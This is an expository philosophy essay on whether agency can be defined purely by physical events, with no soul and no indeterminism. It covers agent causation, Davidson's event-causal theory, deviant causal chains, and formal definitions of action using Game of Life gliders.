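# Can agency be defined by observable events, without an immaterial or undetermined agent?

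## What the question asks

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens by defining an agent, roughly, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. In the broadest sense, anything that causes a change in something else acts on it, so agency is almost everywhere. In the narrowest sense, only intentional action counts, which people typically do for reasons. The behaviour of simpler creatures falls in between. According to the same encyclopedia's *Action*, fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which the fire does not. Philosophers, biologists and researchers in artificial life (the study of lifelike behaviour in computer models) have all asked what that difference consists in.

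One family of answers uses only the events that physics describes. An event is something that happens at a place and time, such as a lamp lighting up. An account of this kind would identify which events in the universe are things that an agent does. It would add no soul or special causal power, and it would allow no exceptions to the laws of nature.

### Doing and happening

A woman raises her arm to catch a waiter's eye. Later, while she is asleep, someone tickles her and the same arm goes up. The two movements could match exactly, yet she did the first, while the second happened to her. In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains if we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. *Arm Raising and Arm Rising* (1980) restates the question in terms of conditions. For "I raised my arm" to be true, my arm must have risen, but that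 is not sufficient, so we can ask whether adding some further condition would be enough. Descartes, Hobbes and Hume all looked for this condition in the cause of the movement, which they took to be a desire, a volition or an act of will. Many later philosophers took the cause to be an intention.

Some philosophers reject the subtraction. *Remarks on the “Thickness” of Action Description* (2022) argues that Wittgenstein attributed the question to an imagined opponent and rejected it himself. In *Agents and their Actions*, Alvarez and Hyman question the received view that actions are events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Events* (2002) describes an alternative view, on which an action is the relation between an agent and an event that the agent brings about. If that is right, actions cannot be found among events. A weaker project would still be possible. The events in and around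 the body may always differ between someone raising an arm and the arm merely going up, and that difference could pick out the agent even if the raising is not itself one of the events.

The harder puzzle comes from determinism, the thesis that the state of the universe at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that comes later. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, a man walks to the fridge for a beer. If determinism is true, the state of the world in 1900 and the laws already entailed that he would. Whether determinism is true remains unsettled. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2017) explains why determinism seems to threaten agency. An agent makes things happen, but if the laws determine everything that happens, the agent did not make it happen. So either the laws leave something open or there are no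 agents.

Laws that fix only probabilities do not obviously make room for agency. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, point out that nothing inside such a universe can bring about anything beyond what its laws produce anyway, whether or not those laws involve chance. A person whose arm jerks up at random has not raised it, just as they have not when tickling makes it jerk up.

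One can resist the dilemma's premise that an action cannot be due to both physical laws and the agent. Ted's thirst and the sight of the game on television also led him to the fridge, and these look like his reasons for going, not like outside forces. Biehl does not conclude that agents are an illusion. The same laws hold in a region of space with a human in it and in a region without one, but the region with the human is usually far more dangerous. The difference must therefore lie in what each region contains and how that develops. The biologist Stuart Kauffman, writing for the website Edge, draws the same contrast. Physics contains only happenings, and a bacterium that swims up a glucose gradient to feed is just a physical system, yet we say that it does something. He suggests that such a system must be able to replicate itself and perform a thermodynamic work cycle, but says he is not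 sure of the answer.

### Four claims that come apart

To say that observable events suffice to define agency is to make several claims at once:

- Agency needs no immaterial ingredient.
- Agency needs no indeterminism, that is, no point at which the laws leave the future open.
- Observation can establish whether something is an agent.
- An agent need not be identical with any particular matter.

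People often accept or reject together the claims that an agent is immaterial and that its actions are undetermined, but the two are logically separate. Someone may hold that a person is only a living body, and also that the body acts only where the laws of nature leave two outcomes open. Even agent causation, the view that the agent itself causes the action and not only events in the agent, does not require a soul, since the agent could be an animal.

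The reverse combination is also possible, since someone can believe in an immaterial soul and still hold that laws of nature fix every movement of the body. The idea of supervenience helps explain how. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second differs as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last molecule of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours, because that arrangement supervenes on the molecules, but it need not have the same price, which depends on who painted it. According to the same entry, nearly everyone accepts some version of the thesis that the mental supervenes on the physical, including followers of Descartes, who take the mind to be immaterial. They can hold that laws of nature tie each state of the soul to a state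 of the brain.

The claim that agency can be defined by observable events is also independent of the claims about immateriality and determinism. Some philosophers, drawing on Kant, contend that one must study action from the standpoint of the person acting, and not from outside. Someone could accept this and still believe that people are wholly material and their movements wholly determined, but would deny that an observer can find agency in those movements. "Observation" can also mean observing only outward behaviour or the inner workings as well, and the more restricted it is, the bolder the claim.

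How well an observer can predict events also doesn't settle whether determinism is true. Laplace illustrated determinism with an intelligence that knows every force and position and so foresees the whole future, but no intelligence inside a world like ours could carry out the calculation. An observer's surprise at a movement therefore doesn't show whether the laws of nature fixed it. Conversely, parts of a world without determinism might be easy to predict.

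A strict materialist might identify the agent with the particular cells of one brain and say that replacing them all would produce a different agent. He accepts the first three claims and rejects the last, that the agent is not identical with any particular matter. A believer in reincarnation does nearly the opposite. She accepts the last claim because she thinks the agent is a soul that moves from one body to the next.

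### Patterns in changing matter

A materialist who lets an agent change its matter and a believer in reincarnation could both say that an agent lacks material substance, but they would mean different things. In philosophy, a substance is a thing, as opposed to an event, that has properties and persists while they change. Fido the dog, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Substance* (2004), is a substance because he can be in his kennel and then out of it and remain Fido. A substance may be material, as Fido is, or immaterial, as souls would be. To "lack material substance" can therefore mean to consist of non-physical stuff, or to be a pattern that physical stuff realises, with different stuff taking part at different times. Such a pattern is entirely physical but isn't identical to any piece of matter.

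The clearest illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, which Gardner (1970) introduced to the public. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and time advances in steps. At each step a live cell stays live if two or three of its neighbours are live, a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are, and every other cell is dead at the next step. The game has no players and no element of chance. Each generation is "a pure function of the one before" (LifeWiki, *Conway's Game of Life*), so the game is deterministic.

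Certain arrangements of live cells travel. The smallest of these is the glider, shown here over four steps in the same sixteen cells, with # for a live cell:

```
step 0    step 1    step 2    step 3    step 4
.#..      ....      ....      ....      ....
..#.      #.#.      ..#.      .#..      ..#.
###.      .##.      #.#.      ..##      ...#
....      .#..      .##.      .##.      .###
```

At step 4 the original shape is back, one cell further down and one to the right. It shifts by the same amount every four steps for as long as nothing gets in its way. But the cells only switch on and off where they are; none of them moves. At step 4 only one of the five live cells was also live at the start (second row, third column), and it went dead at step 3 before coming back. By step 8 the glider shares no cells with its starting position.

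So a glider persists and travels, and it is not identical with any set of cells. It is not an extra ingredient either, because gliders supervene on cells. Two grids with the same cells live at every step contain the same gliders, and the rule is stated without reference to gliders. This does not make a glider an agent, but it does show that an entity can outlast its material in a universe that contains only cells and one fixed rule. A critic may reply that it takes an observer to see five live cells as one thing. Some philosophers would not find it strange to call a glider an object, because on a view that goes back to Nelson Goodman, objects and events are the same kind of entity, and an object is a "monotonous" event.

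To speak of one glider through all its changes of shape is already to ignore detail. The general name for this is coarse-graining: grouping many detailed states into one broader state and describing the system by the broader states. Biehl and Polani use an exact version. They divide a system into a memory, *m*, and its environment, *e*, and put two environmental states *e*₁ and *e*₂ into the same group when

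*p*(*m*′ | *m*, *e*₁) = *p*(*m*′ | *m*, *e*₂)

for every present memory state *m* and every next memory state *m*′. Here *p* stands for probability, so the condition is that exchanging one environmental state for the other makes no difference to what the memory does next. Take a simple thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off at 20 or above, and let the position of its switch be the memory. Rooms at 12 and at 17 degrees fall into one group, because both leave the switch in the "on" position. Rooms at 21 and 25 fall into another. The colour of the curtains drops out altogether. For the purpose of describing the switch, an enormous number of possible rooms has shrunk to two, and the laws of the system did the grouping once someone had decided where the memory ends and the environment begins.

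### What a definition has to do

A definition of agency by events has to include clear cases, such as a woman raising her arm or a cat stalking a bird, and exclude stones. Many criteria that exclude stones still admit other things that nobody wants to count as agents. Biehl proposes that an entity is a pattern in which every part makes every other part more probable, as the parts of a living body do. He remarks that soap bubbles also have this property, so it cannot be enough for agency. Intuition is a fair guide to people and stones but a poor one to many cases in between, since people readily see desires and intentions in animated shapes on a screen.

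The definition must also avoid presupposing an agent. If an agent is a being that can act, and an action is an event that an agent does, the definitions are circular and neither is tied to anything in physics. "An agent is whatever pursues goals" is no better until someone explains what it is for a physical system to have a goal, without referring to wanting or trying. Words that look neutral, such as "abstraction", can raise the same problem. In the online discussion *What is an agent in reductionist materialism?*, a contributor considers the reply that an agent is just an abstraction, then asks, "An abstraction for whom?"

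Supervenience does not provide a definition either. It may well be true that two universes with all the same events would contain all the same agents. Agency would then depend on events, but a definition must specify which arrangements of events amount to an agent.

The thermostat is a useful test of any proposal. It measures the temperature, switches the heating, and brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. In this it resembles the ant more than the stone. But an engineer can explain each switch by a metal strip that bends as it warms, without mentioning goals. The thermostat plainly has no soul, and its workings can be inspected. Anyone who counts it as an agent has to explain what it has in common with the cat, and anyone who doesn't has to say, in terms of events, what it lacks.

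## Substances and events as causes of action

An engineer can explain how a thermostat works by its bending metal strip, without mentioning the thermostat as a whole. If a physiologist could likewise explain a woman's raising her arm by events in her nerves and muscles, it is hard to see what would be left for her to do. Some philosophers conclude that she must cause something herself, as a persisting thing, in addition to what the events in her cause. Others think that her raising her arm consists only in the right events in her making it rise.

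### Chisholm's argument

Chisholm (1964), in *Human Freedom and the Self*, argues for agent causation from moral responsibility. If a man is responsible for shooting someone, he could have refrained at the moment he fired. If a second man forced the shooter's finger onto the trigger, or compelled him by hypnosis, the shooter could not have refrained and is not responsible. Chisholm thinks the same is true if the shooter's own desires and beliefs caused the shot and he was not responsible for having them. He could no more have refrained than a badly built dam could hold back a flood. If he was responsible for having them, then at some earlier time he could have avoided acquiring them, and we can ask whether something caused him to acquire them.

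G. E. Moore and others had tried to block this argument by taking "he could have done otherwise" to mean only "if he had chosen otherwise, he would have done otherwise", which can be true even if determinism is true. Chisholm answers that this conditional can also be true of a man who could not have chosen otherwise, and so could not have done otherwise.

It doesn't help to suppose that the shot had no cause at all. A shot that came out of the blue would be nobody's responsibility. So Chisholm concludes that at least one event in the act has a cause that is not an event, and that this cause is the man. He borrows an illustration from Aristotle, in which a man moves his hand, the hand moves a staff and the staff moves a stone. A physiologist can fill in the steps between the man and the hand:

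man ⇒ brain event → muscles → hand → staff → stone

Chisholm calls it transeunt causation when one event causes another, and immanent causation when a person causes an event and no other event does. He accepts that immanent causation makes each of us a "prime mover unmoved" whenever we act.

One objection is that people do nothing to their brains, and may not even know they have brains. Chisholm replies by distinguishing what we do from what we make happen. Someone who picks up a staff also disturbs the air and takes the weight off some blades of grass, without knowing it. They could also make the brain event happen without knowing it, though the brain event comes before the staff moves and helps to cause that movement.

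The harder objection is that it is unclear how the man's causing the brain event differs from the event simply happening. No event in him, not even an act of will, can have produced the brain event, because then that event would be the cause. Chisholm says that in one case the man caused it and in the other he didn't, and that there was nothing he did to cause it. He replies that ordinary causation has the same problem. If someone asks what "B caused A" adds to "B happened and then A happened", we can only answer that B caused A.

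The comparison helps him less than he suggests. When B causes A, an experimenter can produce B on some occasions, prevent it on others, and see whether A follows. The man can't be tested this way because he is there on every occasion. C. D. Broad complained in 1952 that a substance leaves the timing of its effects mysterious. If a woman sat in a restaurant all evening, her presence alone does not explain why her arm rose at nine. Two brains could apparently go through exactly the same events, with one containing an action and the other a random firing, and an observer who knew every event in both could not tell which was which.

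The argument also starts from responsibility, so even if every step is sound, it shows only what responsible agents must be like. It does not cover agents such as a cat stalking a bird, which nobody holds responsible. Chisholm later withdrew the contrast he had drawn, and in a 1995 essay he classed agent causation as a kind of event causation.

### Emergent agents and immaterial ones

The argument does not establish what the agent consists of. Chisholm writes of "the agent, whatever he may be". The cause has to be a substance, but it could be a living animal, so someone who believes in agent causation can be a materialist about people. However, she cannot accept that events are the only causes of what material things do.

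Timothy O'Connor defends a version of this kind. He relies on emergentism to explain how agents could have the power to act freely, according to Buckareff's review of his 2000 book (*Timothy O'Connor, Persons & Causes*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* traces emergentism to nineteenth-century British philosophers who rejected both Descartes's souls and a materialism that reduces everything to its parts. Goff, in *Panpsychism and Free Will*, illustrates two kinds of emergence with a party and a demon. The party is nothing more than people dancing and drinking in one place, but if wizards danced a demon into existence, the demon would be something more than the dance, even if it needed the dance to stay in existence. Goff is writing about consciousness, but the causal power O'Connor describes resembles the demon. O'Connor holds that this power depends on the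 body's microphysical structure but calls it "ontologically primitive" (quoted in Potter and Mitchell 2022, *Naturalising Agent Causation*).

On O'Connor's view, as Goff reports it, the agent uses this power to give herself an intention, and the intention leads to the movement. Randolph Clarke proposed in 1993 that the agent and her mental states cause the action together. Her desires, which come and go, then help explain when she acts. Clarke later raised a difficulty for substance causation in general. A substance has its powers because of its properties. Acid, for example, dissolves metal because it is acidic, so the cause seems to be the acid's having that property at that time, which is an event or state rather than a substance. The same objection can be raised against emergent powers. If a woman can form intentions because her brain has given rise to some new property, an opponent will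 say that her having the property causes them. Murray, in *O’Connor’s argument for indeterminism*, separately objects that O'Connor excludes determinism from free action merely by stipulation.

Other defenders of agent causation, of whom E. J. Lowe and Richard Swinburne are the best known, think the agent is something other than the body. In Goff's summary, Lowe's argument for agent causation starts from the fact that people respond to reasons. Lowe thought that if prior causes produced all our decisions, facts about what we ought to do would play no part in explaining our behaviour. The usual reply is that prior causes may be how people respond to reasons. For example, when a driver sees that a bridge is out, the sight causes a belief, which causes him to brake, so the broken bridge is both his reason for braking and one of the causes. Even if Lowe is right about prior causes, his argument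 does not show that the agent is immaterial, so a dualist needs a separate argument for that.

Swinburne tries to make souls less peculiar as causes by holding that all causes are substances. On his view, when a flood breaks a dam, the water causes the break, and saying that one event caused another is just a way of describing what the water did. Laws of nature are generalisations about what substances have the power to do. A soul that moves a body therefore exercises the same kind of causation as water, except that the soul acts intentionally.

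### The closure of physics

The standard objection to immaterial agents is that physical causes leave them no role in producing action. Jaegwon Kim, the philosopher most closely associated with this objection, held that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, a principle called the causal closure of physics. When a neuron fires and starts an arm moving, closure implies that physical causes were enough to make it fire. A soul then either contributed nothing or was a second sufficient cause of a firing that would have happened anyway. It would be odd if every human action had two independent and sufficient causes that always happened to produce the same result.

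Closure does not depend on determinism. If the laws fix only probabilities, we can restate closure as the claim that physical causes fix the probability of each physical event. A soul might then choose among the outcomes that physics leaves open. If its choices made some outcomes more frequent than the physical probabilities allow, this version of closure would be false. If they didn't, the choices would be indistinguishable from chance.

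A dualist can deny closure. Meixner, in *Agent-Causation*, writes that neither science nor philosophy forces us to accept that only physical events cause things, and he finds it implausible that physical events have causal power at all. The denial has some merit, because closure is a general claim about the universe that no physicist has derived from an equation, and nobody has followed every event in a working brain. But it implies that some neurons fire when nothing physical accounts for it, or at a frequency that physical causes don't explain, and neuroscientists could discover this. Where they have worked out how one neuron makes another fire, they have found neurotransmitter molecules, receptors and sodium ions, which is evidence for closure, though well short of proof.

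Closure is also a problem for theories in which the agent is not a soul. Chisholm's brain event has no sufficient cause among events, even if the agent is an animal. A materialist can reply that an animal is physical, so an event it causes has a physical cause. This fits Kim's wording, but it would not satisfy most people who believe in closure, since they mean that earlier physical events are sufficient. Kim raised a similar objection to emergence, asking why, if a higher-level power arises from a physical condition, that condition can't cause everything we attribute to the power. O'Connor must hold that it can't, so he too needs physical events in the brain to be an incomplete set of causes.

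### Davidson's alternative

Donald Davidson developed, from 1963 on, an account of action in which only events are causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the views descended from his account the standard theory of action.

Davidson's account begins with the claim that actions are events, and that one event can have many descriptions. If you flick a switch, turn on the light, illuminate the room and alert a burglar, Davidson counts this as one event described in four ways. You did it intentionally under the description "turning on the light" but not under "alerting the burglar", because you didn't know he was there. An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description, so alerting the burglar is something you did, though unintentionally. If your arm moves because someone is tickling you, the movement is not intentional under any description, so it is not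 an action.

Next, Davidson explains what makes an event intentional. In his early work, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, and a reason consists of a desire and a belief that fit together. The woman in the restaurant wants the waiter's attention and believes that raising her arm will get it. But she could have this desire and belief and raise her arm only to stretch. What makes them the reason for which she acted, on Davidson's view, is that they caused her arm to go up. Putting the steps together, an event is an action of a person's if, under some description:

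- the person wants a certain result;
- the person believes that an event of that description would bring it about;
- this desire and belief cause the event in the right way.

The conditions refer to a person only as the one who has the desire and the belief. They do not use the notion of acting, and the person has no causal role in them beyond that of these states. Many later philosophers, following Michael Bratman, add intentions as a third kind of state, because a person's plans do not seem to reduce to her desires and beliefs.

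Whether this theory defines agency by observable events depends on what desires and beliefs are. If they are internal states that represent the world, the definition must specify which physical states do so, and there is no generally accepted account of this. If they are whatever we attribute to a system in order to predict it, as in Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the difficulty is to account for the observer who attributes them. Davidson also believed that only creatures with language have desires and beliefs, which would exclude the cat as well as the thermostat. The encyclopedia suggests treating the theory as an account of intentional agency, which is one important kind, and allowing for simpler kinds that don't require mental representations.

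### The climber

The words "in the right way" are there because of a case that Davidson himself described. A climber is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight and the danger. He intends to let the man fall by loosening his grip, but the intention so unnerves him that his hand goes slack and the man falls. The climber had a desire and a belief that fit the event and caused it, but he lost his grip rather than letting go.

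Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another example, Chisholm's, a nephew driving to his uncle's house to murder him accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew performs actions, such as steering the car, but the result matches his plan only by coincidence. The climber performs no action at all, so his case is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to define action.

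Defining the right way as the way in which agents cause their movements would be circular. Davidson was pessimistic about finding anything better and suggested that his conditions are necessary for action but not sufficient. Alvin Goldman thought that identifying the right kind of causal chain was a job for science. That might work for human beings, but a description of the normal path through human nerves would not apply to a creature built differently. Others, including Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop, have looked for a general condition stated in terms of events.

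One promising condition is that the movement must depend closely on the intention. If the climber had intended to open his hand slowly, or one finger at a time, his nerves would have given way just the same in the deviant case. When a person lets go on purpose, a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement, and if the rope had snagged he would have adjusted his hand. These are facts about which events would have followed which others, so the condition doesn't rely on an unexplained notion of control. To exclude the nephew's case, we can also require that events follow the agent's plan at least roughly, which they did not there.

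The condition may still be too permissive. A surgeon might read the climber's intentions from his brain and move his fingers to match each one exactly. The movement would then depend on the intention in every detail, but some people will feel that the surgeon is the one opening the hand. One could rule out causal paths that run through another agent's decisions, but then the definition would mention agents. Or one could count the movement as the climber's action and treat the surgeon as an elaborate replacement for a nerve. I find no decisive reason in the example against doing so.

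Defenders of agent causation can easily classify the climber's case correctly by saying that he did not cause his hand to open. But they can find this out only by first judging that he did not let go, whereas an observer can at least check whether the dependence condition is met.

### Does the agent disappear?

Some critics think deviant chains are a symptom of a deeper fault in the event-causal account. A. I. Melden and Thomas Nagel objected that if action consists only of events causing other events, nobody does anything. The person would just be the place where desires and beliefs arise and cause an arm to go up.

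The obvious reply is that the theory was meant to explain what a person's acting consists in, and explaining something does not remove it. When events in a woman's stomach and intestines break down her lunch, she digests it. Nobody concludes that she is missing from the process, or looks for a further act of digesting that she performs herself. The objection works only if a person contributes something to her actions that no event in her could contribute. Chisholm's answer to the question of what an agent's causing consists in gives that contribution no content.

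David Velleman's version is more troublesome because he accepts that only events are causes. A man who has resolved to stop smoking finds himself reaching for a cigarette. His desire and belief cause the movement, but he disowns the desire. Velleman concludes that these do not "add up to the agent's being involved". He proposes that the agent's role is filled by a mental state that a person cannot disown, the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Bratman gives a similar role to a person's long-term policies about which desires to treat as reasons.

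According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alfred Mele thinks this search is a mistake. Agents deliberate and decide, which desires cannot do, so no desire could be the agent. The agent is the human being. The smoker takes part in reaching for the cigarette, though in a defective way, and Mele suggests speaking of a shrinking agent instead of a disappearing one. This seems right, since we would hardly say that the reaching merely happened to the smoker. Velleman may have found a condition for self-control, but a definition of action does not have to include one.

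### The organism as a whole

Potter and Mitchell, who work in genetics and neuroscience, accept that nothing exists beyond the physical but want to keep the agent as a cause. They propose eight criteria for agency, which systems can meet to different degrees. An agent is thermodynamically distinct from its surroundings, persists, and is active from within. Its parts form an integrated whole, and its lowest-level physics leaves the future partly open. Many different microscopic states can realise the same higher-level state of the agent. Its history has shaped it, and things can be good or bad for it as a whole.

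Potter and Mitchell appeal to integration to argue against locating the cause of an action in one part of an organism. When a bacterium swims towards food, a receptor detects the food and a chain of molecular signals leads from the receptor to the flagellum, the tail that drives the cell. But the cell's metabolic state alters how this pathway works, so the same stimulus can lead to different movements. Bacteria also respond to acidity, temperature and salt concentration, and compare present with past concentrations of food as they swim. Potter and Mitchell argue that the pathway looks like an isolated cause only because experimenters hold the rest of the cell constant. Similarly, in animals, running and even small changes in the pupils affect activity in the visual cortex.

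This is good evidence against picking out one small part as the cause, but weaker evidence against event causation. The bacterium's being in a certain total state at a certain time is an event that involves the whole bacterium, and a follower of Davidson could name it as the cause. Potter and Mitchell reply that beliefs and intentions belong only to agents, not to neurons, and that an intention has no causal power apart from the agent who has it. But they also say that the causal role of all an organism's psychological states, taken together as an integrated whole with a history, just is agent causation. If so, agent causation is event causation on a large scale, which is close to what Chisholm came to believe.

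Potter and Mitchell also have to answer Kim, who would locate the cause in the microscopic details. They reply that a neuron fires if enough signals reach it within a short time, and that for most neurons the exact timing of each signal makes no difference. A higher-level state A can therefore be realised by different microscopic arrangements, A′, A″ and A‴. If A″ had occurred instead of A′, the neuron would still have fired, but it would not have fired if A had not occurred in any form. Because the firing depends on A and not on the particular arrangement, Potter and Mitchell conclude that A is the cause.

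The thermostat passes the same test, because its switch responds to whether the room is below 20 degrees, not to the exact temperature. The test therefore supports the legitimacy of higher-level causes without showing that they are agents. The argument also doesn't seem to require indeterminism, since it works equally well for a deterministic thermostat. Potter and Mitchell nonetheless list low-level indeterminacy as a necessary condition. They distinguish the bacterium from the thermostat by its history, arguing that food has a meaning for the bacterium because natural selection built it to respond to food, a response that had kept its ancestors alive.

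On their account, an organism's persistence is the persistence of its pattern of processes. Its atoms are constantly being replaced, so the organism is not identical with any particular matter. Potter (2025), in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, still calls agent causation an emergent, macroscopic causal power, but he objects to extending agency to organisms' development. He argues that the claim that developing organisms purposively control their own development has little empirical support if taken literally.

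### A sequence with its own law

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, argue that integration cannot give the whole any causal power beyond that of its interacting parts. They instead propose a system with two sets of laws, one for its physical parts and one for a higher level, and identify the higher level with the "I" that initiates action.

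They first prove that a simpler arrangement fails. Let *x* be the base, a set of physical quantities such as the strengths of the connections in a neural network. Let *X* be a higher-level function that the base fixes, such as the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network computes. Then *X* = *b*(*x*), where *b* is a rule connecting the levels. Now suppose that the higher-level function appears in the law by which the base changes:

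*x*ₜ₊₁, *v*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*x*ₜ, *v*ₜ, *X*ₜ(*d*ₜ))

Here *d* is an input to the function, and *v* stands for whatever else matters outside the base, which we can take to include *d*. It looks as though *X* influences what happens next. But since *X*ₜ is just *b*(*x*ₜ), we can substitute one for the other, and the law becomes

*x*ₜ₊₁, *v*ₜ₊₁ = *p*′(*x*ₜ, *v*ₜ)

from which *X* has vanished. Ohmura and colleagues call such an *X* an epiphenomenon, something that accompanies the physical process without affecting it.

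Their solution uses several higher-level functions and an index sequence, a list of numbers that specifies which functions to combine and in what order. A pair of sequences gives the two sides of an equation, and the difference between the sides is an error that the system tries to reduce by adjusting its base. In a small invented example, *X* adds 3 to its input and *Y* doubles it, so the base consists of the numbers 3 and 2. One pair of sequences requires that the order of the functions make no difference, *XY* = *YX*. For the input 5, doubling and then adding gives 13, while adding and then doubling gives 16. The error is −3, and the system can remove it by changing the 2 to a 1. If, before any adjustment, the sequences are replaced with a pair that requires *XX* = *Y*, adding 3 twice gives 11, doubling gives 10, and the error is 1. Switching the sequences changes the error, and therefore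 the adjustments the system will make next, even though the base is the same.

So the sequences do not supervene on the base: they can differ while it stays the same. Ohmura and colleagues give them a law of their own, *P*. Writing *c* for the pairs of sequences, *ε*(*c*) for the error they define and *w* for any other variables involved, the whole system is:

*x*ₜ₊₁, *v*ₜ₊₁, *d*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*x*ₜ, *v*ₜ, *ε*(*c*ₜ)(*d*ₜ))

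*c*ᴛ₊₁, *w*ᴛ₊₁ = *P*(*c*ᴛ, *w*ᴛ)

The law *P* changes the system's target equations, and feedback then changes the base so that it satisfies them. Ohmura and colleagues call this agent determinism, because the base does not determine the system's behaviour by itself. They also say that engineers could build such a system without violating any physical law.

If someone builds one, though, something physical has to store the sequences. In a robot it would be a memory chip, and in a brain presumably some state of its cells. Let *m* be the state of that memory, so that *c* = *g*(*m*) for some rule *g*. Let *z* be the complete physical state of the system and its surroundings, including *m*, the base, and whatever mechanism decides when the sequences change. If physical laws govern all of this deterministically, then

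*z*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*z*ₜ), with *c* = *g*(*m*) and *X* = *b*(*x*)

This has the form of an epiphenomenon as Ohmura and colleagues define it. The sequences supervene on *z* but not on *x*, and the proof that removed *X* from the law of the base also removes *c* from the law of the whole. The sequences were independent because the base left out the memory.

If instead nothing physical stores the sequences, two physically identical systems could have different sequences, and since the sequences affect the base, the systems would later behave differently. The sequences would then be really independent of the base, but this would violate the causal closure that Ohmura and colleagues say they preserve, and the "I" would be in the same position as Swinburne's soul.

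They have a partial defence. They accuse Kim of confusing the closure of physics with closure within a single level, and laws covering only *x* would indeed not predict what the system does. A neuroscientist who recorded the strengths of connections but ignored the sequences would miss a cause. *P* might also be the best way to explain the system, since many different memories could hold the same sequence and follow the same rule. But both points also apply to a stored program, and every step of running it is a physical event.

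On this reading, the proposal still defines agency by events. An agent is a system with an internal process that changes its own targets and feedback that brings the rest of the system into line with them. An observer could open the robot, find the memory and watch its contents change. But a heating timer nearly meets this definition. At eleven each night it lowers the target from 20 degrees to 16, by a rule that does not depend on the room's temperature, and the thermostat then adjusts the heating to match. Ohmura and colleagues would exclude the timer because its target is a fixed value on a scale that people chose, whereas the targets in their proposal are relations among the system's own functions. That is a real difference in design, but it is not obvious why it should turn a mechanism into an agent, and they acknowledge that it is not yet clear how a system could arrive at meaningful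 goals.

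## Agents as patterns in a system's history

Unlike Ohmura and colleagues, who gave their agent a second law of its own, Biehl and Polani study universes in which a single transition rule fixes what happens next, or at least how probable it is, at every place and time. They therefore need a definition of action in which an agent adds nothing to what the rule produces.

These universes are far simpler than ours, but Biehl asks whether lawfulness itself excludes agents, and he can study that question in a simple lawful system as well as in real physics. He also does not assume concepts such as energy or work, so if agents turn out to need them, that will be a result of the analysis. Following a review by Barandiaran and colleagues, he takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals. He and Polani define entities, actions and perceptions, and leave goals to future work.

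### Histories, patterns and entities

Each universe is a finite multivariate Markov chain. It consists of several variables, such as the cells of a grid, which take new values at every time step with probabilities that depend only on the values one step earlier. This includes deterministic universes, such as the Game of Life on a finite grid, where every probability is 0 or 1.

Let *J* be the set of places, *T* the set of times, and *V* the set of all pairs of a place and a time. A complete history, *x*ᴠ, gives a value to every pair in *V*, while a pattern, *x*ᴀ, gives values only to the pairs in some chosen subset *A* of *V*. For example, "Cell 3 is live at step 1 and cell 4 is live at step 2" describes a pattern. The states of all the cells that make up a glider from its first step to its last also form a pattern, as do the states of unrelated cells at unrelated times. An entity-set is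 a set of patterns selected by some criterion before we ask which of them act.

Researchers more often model an agent as a fixed part of a system. In the perception-action loop, one variable, *M*, represents the agent's memory and another, *E*, its environment, and each influences the other. Biehl thinks this is too narrow, because a definition of entities must not exclude any feature that some agents have. For example, if one agent is green, the definition can't require all entities to be blue. Living things are composed of parts, they exchange those parts, and they might have been somewhere else or not have existed. A glider has all these features, but the cells it crosses do not, because they exist in every history, including one in which the grid is empty.

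An entity defined as a pattern includes everything that happens to it and everything it does, from beginning to end. This fits what philosophers call four-dimensionalism, the view that things have parts in time as well as in space. The contrasting view is that a thing is wholly present at each moment, as a substance is usually supposed to be. An entity as Biehl defines it can't do anything other than what it does, because then it would be a different pattern. He and Polani therefore define action by comparing the entity with other entities.

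### Acting without altering the rule's results

They start from how people use the word "action". People once took lightning for the act of a god, but stopped when they understood it. Nobody calls a sunrise an action. Biehl suggests that we still attribute actions to animals and people because their nervous systems are hidden and hard to understand. He believes that if we could follow everything that happens in a brain, it would look to us like an apple falling to the ground.

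On this account, whether an event is an action depends on how much the observer knows. To get rid of that dependence, Biehl and Polani look for events that no observer in the entity's surroundings could predict. Take an entity that exists at times *t* and *t*+1 in some possible history. Write *a*ₜ for its state at *t* and *u*ₜ for the state of everything else, its surroundings. The entity acts at *t* if a different possible history contains an entity, with state *b*ₜ and surroundings *w*ₜ, such that:

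- the two entities occupy the same variables at *t*;
- their surroundings at *t* are identical, *u*ₜ = *w*ₜ;
- the entities differ one step later, *a*ₜ₊₁ ≠ *b*ₜ₊₁.

The action is the entity's next state, *a*ₜ₊₁. The conditions are symmetrical, so the other entity acts too.

An observer in the surroundings is part of *u*ₜ, which is the same in both histories, so the observer is in the same state in both and can't tell which entity it is facing. If it saw a difference earlier, no trace of that remains. This reasoning works for any observer, so Biehl and Polani don't need to define what an observer is. Other events may still look like actions to someone who knows too little.

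A glider can act in this sense. Biehl, drawing on work by Randall Beer, shows two gliders that occupy exactly the same cells and differ only in the values of two of them. The Game of Life rule then takes them to different states:

```
            glider 1     glider 2
time t        .#.          .#.
              ..#          .##
              ###          #.#
              ...          ...

time t+1      ...          .##
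              #.#          #.#
              .##          ..#
              .#.          ...
```

Glider 1 is travelling down and to the right, and glider 2 is travelling up and to the right. If the rest of the grid is empty in both histories, nothing outside the glider at time *t* indicates which way it will go. Each glider therefore acts, although the rule involves no chance. Biehl and Polani call this an extent action, because the gliders occupy different cells at *t*+1. In a value action, the entities occupy the same cells, but the cells have different values.

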